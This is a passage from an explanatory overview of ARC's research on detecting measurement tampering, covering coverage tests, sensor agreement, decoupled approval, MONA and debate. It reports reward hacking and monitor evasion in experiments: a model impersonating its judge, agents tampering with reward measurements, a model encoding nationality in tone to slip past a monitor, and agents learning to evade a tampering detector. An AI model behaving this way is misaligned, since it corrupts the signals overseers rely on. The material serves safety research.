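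A predictor may forecast sensor readings well but learn too little about what causes them. For the grid with the diamond and a similar toy problem, the Alignment Research Center expected to need extra training targets, such as the full state of the simulated world, so that the predictor would learn how that world works. Developers can record the full state of a simulation, but not of the world in which a deployed agent acts.

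A more worrying possibility is that a predictor accurately forecasts the results of tampering without representing any difference between tampering and success. The Fermat test for primes shows how a search would exploit this. If someone uses the test to look for a prime greater than 3 that is divisible by 3, no such prime exists, but the search can return 561, a composite number that passes the test. The Alignment Research Center warns that this can happen whenever a search also requires a property that is rare among primes and common among composites. Similarly, a planner given a demanding task could select a tampering plan if few honest plans meet the task's requirements but many tampering plans do.

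If the predictor contained no usable difference between the two, the problem would go beyond anomaly detection. Developers could not train an honest reporter even with perfect labels, because there would be nothing for it to learn to report. Christiano finds it extremely strange that an AI could skilfully deceive people's sensors without "knowing" it, but he doesn't want to dismiss the possibility while "knowing" remains so vague. One of his tentative suggestions is to monitor how hard it is for the AI to answer questions honestly about what is happening, so that developers would notice if it became harder.

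Another approach is to examine the proposer, the part of the system that proposes plans. Developers might make sensors robust enough that a plan almost never fools them by accident. Successful tampering would then require a proposer that deliberately aims at it, and that proposer might contain the distinction that the predictor lacks. Christiano considers this last step the main obstacle, because a proposer might also find successful plans without distinguishing the mechanisms. This is especially likely for a reward-seeking proposer, which only needs to identify plans that score well.

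### Forecasting success without knowing how

People often predict results without working out how others will achieve them. Matolcsi, for example, expects to find food on a shop's shelves because the shop has competent employees whose job is to stock them, although he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He sees no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents.

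A predictor could take the same shortcut when the coding agent hires a contractor. It might forecast that the tests will pass because the contractor is skilled and has instructions to make them pass. If contractors in the training cases always did so by fixing the code, the explanation "a skilled contractor had this job" would cover both those cases and a new one in which the contractor edits the tests. The supervisors would then have the same problem they had when examining the policy.

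Robust sensors do not rule this out. The Alignment Research Center points out that there is always a simple action that leads to tampering, which is to build another agent that tries to tamper. Christiano hopes that this other agent would still have to do something deliberate, so a method that works without outside agents might extend to them. But the forecast would reveal that deliberate step only if the predictor modeled how the agent does the job. If the agent is more capable than the predictor, the predictor might be unable to do this, even when it can confidently forecast that the agent will succeed.

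## How could a test tell a new honest method from tampering?

A useful AI will sometimes have to succeed in ways that nobody saw in training. Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, imagines a robber who builds a swarm of nanobots to carry the diamond out of the vault. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the nanobots holding the diamond, which falls back into place without leaving the vault. The cameras show a diamond because it is still there, but no clean case included nanobots. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could define "the usual reason" so that it covers this rescue but not a hacked camera.

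Matolcsi says his former colleagues agree that a test built only from clean examples would raise a false alarm here. In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one ARC researcher listed false alarms as one of the three objections that seemed most serious.

Supervisors could investigate every alarm. The Alignment Research Center thinks this may be acceptable when the danger is a sudden betrayal, because supervisors can apply extra oversight whenever the situation is unfamiliar. But for tampering, the Center considers it "absolutely necessary" that the test also work on unfamiliar cases. Investigating helps only if people can work out what happened. If they can't follow a battle between nanobots, for example, they have only the camera footage they were trying to check.

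### Two sensors and one diamond

If nobody attempts a theft in any clean case, "nobody tried to steal the diamond" explains the camera's reading just as well as "the diamond is safe" does. With only one sensor, ARC sees no way to specify which of these events people care about, so a successful defence against theft could look as abnormal as tampering. ARC proposes adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and asking why the two sensors agree.

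| What happens | Is the diamond safe? | Why the camera and the plate agree |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | Yes | Both respond to the diamond |
| The AI stops a robber | Yes | Both respond to the diamond |
| A robber takes the diamond and tampers with both sensors | No | The robber made each one look right |

The causal histories of the two readings share the event "the diamond is safe" whether the AI stopped a robber or no robber came, but not when there is tampering. ARC wants to use this overlap to identify the event that people care about, without having to define a diamond or list every acceptable way of protecting one.

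A simplified model shows how this would work. Let D be the part of each reading that comes from a real diamond and T the part that comes from tampering, and suppose that D and T vary independently. Each sensor also has some random noise of its own, e₁ or e₂:

camera = D + T + e₁

plate = D + T + e₂

The covariance of the readings, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is then

Cov(camera, plate) = Var(D) + Var(T)

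Var is the variance, or how much a quantity varies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Var(D) is 0.16 and Var(T) is 0.001 in training. The real diamond then accounts for 99.4% of the agreement between the sensors, and tampering accounts for the other 0.6%. If the supervisors allow a sub-explanation to leave out up to 1% of the training behaviour, it can omit tampering as a reason for the agreement, but not the diamond.

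On its own, this is just the stricter coverage test applied to the agreement. It would still flag a clever defence, because a sub-explanation could omit defences too if they were rare enough in training. ARC therefore also requires the sub-explanation to account for each sensor's reading separately in the new case.

Under tampering, a sub-explanation can meet this requirement by including two facts, that the robber made the camera look right and that the robber made the plate look right. It can still leave out tampering as a reason for the camera and the plate to agree. Their agreement then has no explanation, so the supervisors flag the case.

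This is impossible when the defence succeeds. The sub-explanation can account for the camera's reading only if it includes the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe, and for the training cases only if it includes the fact that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree. Together these facts explain why the sensors agree in the new case, so the defence passes.

The same reasoning might help with the coding agent, which the stricter coverage test flagged for using a new debugger as well as for editing its tests. Suppose the supervisors also check whether the program can open last year's files. A fix made with the debugger passes both the tests and the file check because the code works. An agent that edits the tests has to fake the file check separately, and the method would flag the agreement between the two results.

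ARC suggests trying the idea on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, in which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. Two sensors each report whether a single cell is alive. In every clean case where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider triggered both. The test should flag cases where two separate gliders happened to arrive 200 steps apart. ARC expects that training a network to tell these cases apart would work, but that doing it through anomaly detection would not be trivial.

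### Where two sensors fall short

Two sensors may share a cause that isn't quite what people want. If a robber swaps the diamond for a piece of glass of the same colour and weight, the camera and the plate both respond to the glass, so their readings share the cause "something of the right colour and weight is on the plate". A third sensor that measures hardness would expose the glass but not a better fake. ARC replies that two sensors are only the simplest case, and that the real world offers a far richer set of relationships.

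Supervisors can select only from the mechanisms in the training explanation, so they can pass the nanobot case only if that explanation already contains the nanobots' defence of the diamond. This is plausible if the predictor understands how to stop a robber but never saw it happen. If nothing in the explanation connects nanobots to a safe diamond, no selection from it can account for the camera's reading, and the supervisors have no basis for passing the case.

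ARC thought the method was plausible for simple explanations that track averages, variances and similar statistics through a network's calculations. It put the idea mostly on hold until it knew how its explanations would work. At one point, ARC expected significant progress within six months on checking whether a given explanation accounts for a behaviour. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC* in 2026, Christiano said there was still philosophical work to do on how to refer to the causes of patterns in people's observations, and not just to the observations.

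### Removing part of the plan

A second proposal relies on contradictory sensor readings, which half-finished tampering tends to produce. If an AI fakes one camera's image but not the other's, the faked one shows a diamond and the other shows an empty vault. If it carries out only half of an honest defence, the robber may get the diamond, and both cameras would then show an empty vault. The supervisors would therefore remove parts of a plan, use the predictor to forecast the sensor readings, and reject the plan if any of these partial versions gave contradictory readings.

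The test doesn't require a familiar method of protection. If the AI removed half its nanobots, it might lose the diamond, but the cameras would then show that the diamond was gone.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) rely on a related difference in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They argue that failed attempts to tamper might leave evidence, whereas an AI that isn't trying to tamper might never leave any. One of their methods trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to recognise cases in which the measurements contradict each other. They hope the probe will also react when the tampering succeeds and all the measurements agree. Removing steps from a plan would create failed attempts on purpose, which would help with an AI that tampers only when it is sure to succeed.

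Matolcsi considers the deletion proposal clever and possibly useful, but he raises several objections. The table shows the test's results for four plans. The results for the last two are wrong.

| Plan | Cameras if the AI carries out the whole plan | Cameras if it carries out only part | Does the test flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door and bar the window | Both show a diamond | The robber gets in, and both show an empty vault | No |
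| Let the robber in and put a photograph in front of each camera | Both show a diamond | One shows a diamond and the other an empty vault | Yes |
| Let the robber in and hire someone to fake both cameras | Both show a diamond | The AI hires nobody, and both show an empty vault | No, although this is tampering |
| Guard the diamond and both cameras against a robber who fakes footage | Both show a diamond | The robber takes the diamond and fakes the unguarded camera, while the other shows an empty vault | Yes, although this is honest |

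When an AI delegates the tampering to people or to another AI, its own plan may have no halfway point at which only one camera is fake. Matolcsi thought ARC might handle this by removing parts of the explanation of why the plan works, instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would have a separate step for each camera the hired people fake, and removing either step would produce a contradiction. But as with the contractor who edits the tests, this works only if the predictor models how the hired people do the job.

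In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano conceded part of the worry about delegation. He agreed that if an AI builds another AI, neither people nor the first AI will know for certain whether the new one is aligned. He added that ARC doesn't promise that all future systems will be aligned, and that it hopes to give AIs that do research the same alignment techniques it gives human researchers. This is a reasonable limit on ARC's aims, but it doesn't repair the deletion test, because a tamperer can also delegate to ordinary people.

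No one has proposed a solution to the case of the honest guard, and Matolcsi says that ARC acknowledges this weakness. The weakness seems serious because a capable thief would often have a reason to hide the theft. The more the AI does to keep its sensors accurate, the more steps there are whose removal produces contradictory readings.

He worries less about the amount of computation. A plan with 30 steps has 2³⁰ possible subsets, a little over a billion, but he expects an efficient search could find the revealing ones. Removing one step at a time would need only 30 predictions, though an AI could defeat this test by faking each camera in two independent ways. The predictor would also have to be accurate about plans with missing steps, which it may rarely have seen.

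Matolcsi's more basic complaint is that the proposal has little to do with ARC's explanations. If an AI wrote its plans in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and see how the predictions changed. If people couldn't read the plans, researchers could delete pieces at random or add noise to the AI's activations, which is sometimes called "getting the AI drunk". He thinks such experiments are very promising, but he doesn't see why they need heuristic arguments. He also doesn't know what it would mean to remove part of an explanation. For example, an honest defence works partly because gravity is constant, and he has no idea whether removing that fact from the explanation would make the cameras contradict each other.

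He acknowledges that he may have misunderstood the proposal. His posts also came out before much of what is now central to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work, according to a researcher there writing in 2026. But ARC's more recent progress has been on finding explanations and doesn't address these objections.

### Can two mechanisms always be told apart?

Both proposals assume that the predictor's computation differs between tampering and success in a way that someone can detect efficiently. ARC's main hope is that whenever two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can produce the same output, there is an efficient way to tell which one did. Christiano gave this general principle roughly a 20% chance.

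The hardest case he has found is the Fermat test, which the composite number 561 (3 × 11 × 17) passes just as every prime does. The stronger Rabin-Miller test catches 561 by exposing structure that the Fermat test misses. It finds the remainder 67, whose square is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 divides 67² − 1, which is 66 × 68. A prime that divides this product must also divide 66 or 68. But 561 divides neither, because its factors 3 and 11 divide only 66 and its factor 17 divides only 68.

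The Alignment Research Center also describes a test known as AKS, which puts an unknown X into the calculation. If n is prime, (1 + X)ⁿ and 1 + Xⁿ are the same once every coefficient is replaced by its remainder after division by n. For n = 5, the expansion is

(1 + X)⁵ = 1 + 5X + 10X² + 10X³ + 5X⁴ + X⁵

and 5 divides every coefficient between the first and the last. For n = 561, the coefficient of X³ leaves a remainder of 187, which shows that 561 is composite. Writing out every term would take too long for a large number, so the practical test sets Xʳ equal to 1 for some small r, which keeps the expression short.

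So the Fermat test is not a counterexample to the principle. But it shows that the principle can be true without helping supervisors much, because they also need a way to find the procedure that separates the mechanisms.

Christiano wanted a recipe that derives the stronger test from the weaker one, for example by specifying which parts of the Fermat test to randomise. The recipe should need fewer parameters than the Fermat test, so that finding it would be no harder than finding the test. He thought this plausible, particularly for AKS. But a general recipe would have to uncover, without using any facts about numbers, something about testing for primes that nobody knew until the 1970s. He called this "a tall order", and said finding such a recipe would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the principle.

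### A hidden assignment and a hidden trigger

ARC's other mathematical example concerns matching, such as giving each of several workers a different job. With two workers and two jobs, write a random number in a grid wherever a worker can do a job, and 0 wherever they can't:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | a | b |
| Worker B | c | d |

The determinant of this grid is ad − bc. The product ad is nonzero only if A can do job 1 and B can do job 2, and bc is nonzero only if they can do the jobs the other way round. The determinant is therefore zero if neither assignment works, and almost certainly nonzero if at least one does. The same is true of larger grids, and a computer can find the determinant quickly without listing the assignments. The answer depends on whether a full assignment exists, even though the calculation never produces one.

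This undermines the intuition that a hidden structure can't affect a computation's output without appearing somewhere inside it. But like the Fermat test, it doesn't refute the principle, because there are efficient ways to find an assignment.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later studied a related question as a game. An attacker receives a randomly drawn input, called the trigger, and changes a function's output on that input while leaving it the same on almost all others. The defender receives the altered function and an input, and must say whether the input is the trigger. ARC had written that if the defender could reliably win such a game, that would be meaningful evidence that people can distinguish the mechanisms inside a model.

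ARC found that the defender can win when the functions are decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, or come from a sufficiently simple class. But it also showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for programs in general, because an attacker can scramble a program without changing what it computes.

That counts against a fully general principle, but it may matter less for neural networks. An attacker who deliberately scrambles a program poses a harder problem than ordinary training does, and developers can watch a network as it learns. It is still an open question whether the defender in the game does better after seeing how the attacker built the function.

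Christiano also suspects that the diamond differs usefully from a prime number, because being prime is close to a brute fact, with little internal structure for a test to reveal. A predictor that understands how a vault works would have to represent light, cameras, locks and robbers, and it is hard to see how it could forecast a successful trick in detail without representing the trick. He suggests trying to prove that this kind of mechanical understanding rules out cases like the Fermat test, then checking whether real AI systems have it.

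If no efficient test can distinguish tampering from success, ambitious interpretability would also face a serious problem, because researchers could understand everything else about a model and still not know which of its predictions involve tampering. Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, would not help if the best plans came from a predictor that couldn't tell the two apart. Even then, Christiano thinks developers might manage these problems for a long time, possibly until AI systems are well beyond human ability.

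## Why must the training signal be trustworthy, and how could one be supplied?

Every version of the coverage test, including those that compare two sensors, defines normal behaviour by the cases used to form the explanation. If the model earned its good scores in those cases by producing only the appearance of good outcomes, that becomes the normal reason for a good score, and later tampering counts as normal too.

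*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from Google DeepMind. A model was trained to solve maths problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a weaker model judging whether each answer was right. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, doing so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete and almost always by the 60% mark. Supervisors explaining its high scores at that point would probably have to include the impersonation. A wrong answer that later won approval by impersonation would then pass the coverage test, while a solution approved for its mathematics alone might set off an alarm.

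### How a signal goes wrong

A signal can be untrustworthy because of three different faults, and a repair for one may do nothing for the others.

| Fault | Example with the coding agent | What supervisors find if they recheck the training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The tests never try an empty file, so code that crashes on one still passes | Errors, if they use better tests |
| Rare tampering that nobody noticed | A misconfigured server left the tests editable in a few tasks, and the agent edited them | Errors, if they look at the right few tasks |
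| Labels that are right only because the cases were easy | The agent could never edit the tests, and passing always meant that the code worked | No errors |

Wrong labels do the most damage when they are systematic. If raters always accept a certain kind of false claim, making such claims becomes a common, and therefore normal, way to score well. Rare tampering does less harm as long as it affects a share of the training cases smaller than ε, the share that the stricter coverage test can leave out.

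When the cases are merely easy, the signal has no errors to correct, but a human simulator can still pass training, and a million more easy cases would not expose it. How much this matters depends on what the supervisors are explaining. Easy cases are a problem for explaining the policy, but they are what the supervisors need to explain the outcome predictor's forecasts. To explain the forecasts, the signal has to be right only on the cases the explanation is based on, which is a much weaker requirement than being right everywhere.

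### Cases in which tampering is impossible

The simplest way to get such a signal is to collect cases in which nobody could have tampered. For the diamond, developers could guard the vault and its cameras themselves. For the coding agent, they could keep the test files read-only and have programmers read the code.

This assumes that the developers know every route to the measurement and can close it, and that the cases can be varied enough to be useful while staying clean. Matolcsi thinks the cases probably can't be both, because a sufficiently diverse training set would already include some misbehaviour by the AI.

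One experiment suggests how much protecting the training signal can help. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D world. An agent trained in the standard way received its score through the distance between two blocks, which it could push or throw. It tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of only 1.0. Another agent, which received its true reward through a channel it could not tamper with, earned an average of 14.8.

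The protected agent still disturbed the blocks enough to count as tampering in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, since moving them did not raise its score. So even a well-behaved agent can corrupt some readings, and supervisors who collected its readings as clean cases would have some corrupted ones among them from the start. The experimenters could also protect the signal easily because they had written the simulation, but nobody can read the true reward directly when the task is to look after a patient or run a company.

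### A slow model that people trust

When people can't check an AI's answers, a weaker AI might be able to. Matolcsi describes a simplified problem that ARC calls safe distillation. Developers have a trusted model T, which reaches good answers through long chains of reasoning, and they train a model U to solve the same tasks much faster. They worry that U is a schemer that gives good answers only during training.

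In this set-up, supervisors no longer need to define "the usual reason". An anomaly is a case in which U does something different from what T would do. Supervisors want to detect such cases in about the time U takes, without running T. This seems possible in principle, because U solves the same problems and should contain the information needed to predict T's answer. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC's rough idea was to find parts of U that play the same role as parts of T and use them to make that prediction.

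Matolcsi doubts that such parts exist in general. Suppose U is a strong chess network and T is an exhaustive search, which compares every possible line of play. If each position allowed 30 moves, looking only eight moves ahead would mean comparing 30⁸ lines, more than 650 billion. U and T often choose the same move, and supervisors want to know when U deliberately chooses a bad one. But he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search.

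He considers realistic cases about as hopeless, for example when U answers in a single pass through its network while T writes out pages of reasoning. If the models can also search the web or ask people, their agreement depends partly on what the web contains and whom they ask, so comparing the two networks could not fully explain it.

The chess objection counts against using T as a guide to U's internals, but T could still supply labels. Developers could run T on a few thousand training cases, however long that took, and keep only those in which it confirmed U's answer. The coverage test would then start from checked cases, without anyone having to match T's parts to U's. This works only if T is right, which Matolcsi gives two reasons to doubt. It is unclear how far extra thinking time can make up for lower ability, and a trustworthy model might not stay trustworthy if it ran for a very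 long time as a bureaucracy of its own copies. Any blind spot in T would also produce systematically wrong labels in the training cases.

Catastrophe detection is an easier task for T, which only has to judge whether an action that U proposes would be catastrophic. If the detector were fast, developers could use it to block dangerous actions. ARC assumed it had a reliable detector that was too slow for this. It hoped to join the detector to U, treat the pair as one model, and explain why that model so rarely reports a catastrophe. Tracing the output back through the detector would focus the explanation on the parts of U that matter for safety. But according to Matolcsi, ARC had no plan for the tracing and mostly hoped that assuming a reliable detector would be a useful intermediate step.

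A catastrophe detector is also limited as a source of labels because it checks only for catastrophes. An agent that edits a test file has not caused one, so the detector would mark the case as acceptable. Developers could widen the definition of catastrophe to include all tampering, but then the detector would have to solve the original problem.

### Feedback that the AI cannot turn to its advantage

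Another idea, from Uesato and colleagues, is to leave the agent able to tamper with the measurement but ensure that training does not reward tampering. In standard training, an agent receives a score for the action it just took. If the action raises the score by corrupting it, training makes that action more likely.

Decoupled approval separates the two. In each situation s, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks its supervisor about the other, k. Training then adjusts only the probability of k:

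Δθ = α (δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)

Here δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval of k, and c is the amount by which the agent's behaviour has corrupted the score. As in the earlier policy-gradient formula, θ is the network's weights and α sets the step size. Because c depends on what the agent did and not on what it asked about, and ∇ log π(k | s) averages to zero over the queries the agent might make, c drops out of the average update.

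Suppose the supervisor gives honest work a score of 1 and tampering a 0, but tampering adds 100 to whatever score comes back. In standard training, tampering gets 100 and honest work gets 1. With decoupling, if the agent tampers one time in ten, tampering adds 10 to the score on average, whichever action the agent asks about. Queries about honest work then return 11 on average and queries about tampering return 10, so training still favours honest work. The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering, as long as it approves of useful work more.

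| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward by a protected route | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of the protected agent. The table shows the policy-gradient versions of the two approval methods. With Q-learning, a different algorithm, tampering fell from 26% without decoupling to 12% with it.

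These results depend on a supervisor whose approval was accurate. Uesato and colleagues used a network already trained on the true reward, so their method protected a signal that was already good. The mathematics also assumes that corruption raises the score of every query equally. This assumption fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves. One example would be an assistant persuading its user that persuasion is good for him. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings, but they suspect the method might still work when such actions are rare.

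Persuasion is the case that matters most for general assistants. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher at the Alignment Research Center wants decoupled feedback so that an AI makes the world better in the user's eventual judgement, rather than merely influencing the user to judge it favourably. He considers separating the two a real technical problem.

### Approval of one step at a time

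In that experiment, most of the drop in tampering came from training the agent only on approval of its next action, before any decoupling. Without decoupling, the agent tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but it did not go out of its way to reach the blocks.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this into a method for language models. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An overseer judges how useful each step looks for the rest of the task, and training rewards the step on that basis and ignores everything that happens afterwards:

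a*(s) = argmax over a of [r(s, a) + A(s, a)]

Here r is the immediate reward for the step, and A is the overseer's approval of that step. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from all later steps instead of A. Under MONA, a step whose only use is to set up a later trick earns nothing extra unless the overseer approves of it.

In one experiment, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader scored the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it had not seen. Training with MONA used the same scores and produced a model with a lower measured reward but better code. If supervisors built an explanation from the first model's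 successes, it would include easy tests as part of the normal reason the code passed.

In a second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always gave the correct answer and cash flow gave it only 70% of the time, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training hid nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

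The hidden code returned when Farquhar and colleagues changed how they calculated approval. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and scored the copy's decision, instead of judging whether the summary looked useful. The model being trained learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries. Approval therefore has to depend on what the overseer expects from a step, not on the step's outcome. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces a third experiment, in which an agent blocks a camera so that it can score twice, and has begun to test learned forms of approval. It warns that MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, until MONA is no different from ordinary reinforcement learning.

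MONA does not prevent tampering that takes only one step. The coding model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and it would still gain by misleading the overseer about a single step. A model that took whatever step its overseer would approve of could therefore be as difficult a case for a coverage test on its policy as any other reward-seeker.

MONA also makes systems less capable. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that current systems probably did not need MONA, but that was before incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which took many steps.

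### Helping the judge

If approval is only as good as the overseer's judgement of each step, developers need ways to improve that judgement. The best-studied way is debate between two AI systems, judged by a person or a weaker AI. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single AI adviser.

In recent experiments, debate improved people's judgments, while advice from a single adviser did not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific development, then chose again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or hearing from a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not really change with an adviser (51.3%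 to 48.8%). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19, where debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Better advisers may not help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts an earlier finding that judges agree more often with a stronger adviser and become less accurate as a result.

But participants who guessed at random would have been right half the time. Labels that are wrong in more than four out of ten cases can't define normal behaviour for a test that might tolerate 2% contamination. Carro and colleagues got up to 65.3% accuracy with weighted voting among several judges, and they found that highly confident judgements after a debate were more reliable. Developers could keep only the cases on which judges were confident, though these would tend to be easier.

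AI judges start with higher accuracy than human judges and gain less consistently from debate. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 study, however, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

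In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible reason for the mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with one model answering, a critic agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judging. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could check both conditions before relying on a judge. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

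Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. For a coverage test, accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because a wrong answer that a judge accepts becomes part of the explanation of good behaviour, while a right answer that a judge rejects only drops out of the training cases.

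None of these debaters had trained against their judge. In the maths experiment with the impersonated judge, Kenton and colleagues also trained a model to play both solver and critic, with the critic receiving whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy then held steady, while without a critic it fell as the reward kept rising. Developers who lack the true answers would not know when to stop training, so they need a method whose results don't get worse if they continue.

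In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of up to 150 words, and think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers impose such limits. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. They also warn that judges may find persuasive falsehoods harder to spot in subjects without clear right answers, where developers most need help.

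### Can anomaly detection supply its own signal?

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. ARC's methods need a mathematically defined function, however slow, that scores a model's outputs or states of the world. The author would like this function to describe an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. But he expects it will be years before anyone can test ways of training for this. In a footnote, he suggests that anomaly detection might help to find such a target, since developers want a world that looks good because it is good, not because someone hacked the cameras.

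A small set of trusted cases could define what is normal, and supervisors could then use the coverage test to sort a much larger set that nobody has checked. The test needs a trusted signal before it can help produce one, but this circularity is harmless if the trusted signal comes from different cases than the ones being sorted.

Suppose they have 1,000 clean cases and 100,000 unchecked ones, of which 3,000 involve tampering (these numbers are invented). If the test catches 95% of the tampering and wrongly flags 10% of the honest cases, then 150 tampered cases and 87,300 honest ones pass. Tampering falls from 3% of the set to less than 0.2%, which might be clean enough for the stricter coverage test.

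Repeating the process would not necessarily remove the last 150 cases, because they already look normal to this test. Supervisors would need another source of information about them, such as a better sensor or a slow trusted model. A small clean set will also miss some honest methods. If an honest method appears in one in 1,000 cases, there is about a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 clean cases includes it, and the test will then flag it every time. People could investigate a sample of the flagged cases and add the honest ones to the clean set.

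A more serious problem would arise if developers trained a model to satisfy the test. Uesato and colleagues built a detector from labelled examples of tampering, and it caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it. When they trained a new agent with the detector's output as a penalty, it learned to move each of the two blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. They suggest that developers could instead use a detector only to decide whether to deploy a system. A test that examines reasons might be harder to evade than one trained on examples, but until someone shows this, it seems safer to use it to sort cases and keep it out of the reward.

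Sorting also fails if the supervisors apply the test to a reward-seeker's policy instead of the outcome predictor. All 3,000 tampered cases then pass the test, as do the honest ones, and the larger set is as contaminated as before.

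## How well do anomaly detectors separate reasons in experiments?

Nobody can yet run the coverage test on a large language model, because nobody can produce the explanations it needs. Researchers have instead built cruder detectors that flag a case when the network's activations look unlike those in trusted cases. Most experiments with these detectors don't test the counterexample, because the researchers trained the bad behaviour into the network separately from the good behaviour. A reward-seeker produces both with one mechanism, which should make its harm harder to detect.

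### Scoring a case by its distance from normal

To build one common detector, supervisors run the network on trusted cases and record its activations at one layer. They calculate the average activations, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. They then score a new case with activations x by its Mahalanobis distance D from the average:

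D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This measures distance relative to the usual variation. As an invented example, suppose a layer has only two activations, which vary independently. The first averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and the second averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A case at (14, 5) has a distance of 1, because the first activation often varies by 4. A case at (10, 7) has a distance of 4, even though it is only half as far from the average in absolute terms. The supervisors flag any case whose distance is above a threshold, such as one that only 1% of trusted cases exceed.

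A network can be in an unusual state without acting for a different reason. Xu's adding network would have unusual activations when it received larger numbers, even if it added them in the usual way. A network could also switch to a different method while its activations barely changed. The distance also doesn't account for which activations affect the output.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to capture a model's reasons more directly with attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if researchers replaced the activations in one part of the network, for example with their average. A detector can then look for unusual patterns in these estimated effects. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that used activations alone.

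### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when a prompt named the character Alice and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it named Bob. The rule of thumb still often gave the right answer. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

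The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that a simple detector averaged 0.95 in an earlier version of the experiment. But every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so the detector could succeed by detecting the name.

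Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind. They fitted their detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the other 12 names of each kind. The distance detector averaged 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, but its scores varied widely between tasks. The table covers four tasks on which both models had learned the two methods.

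| Task | Mistral, average of all detectors | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average of all detectors | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
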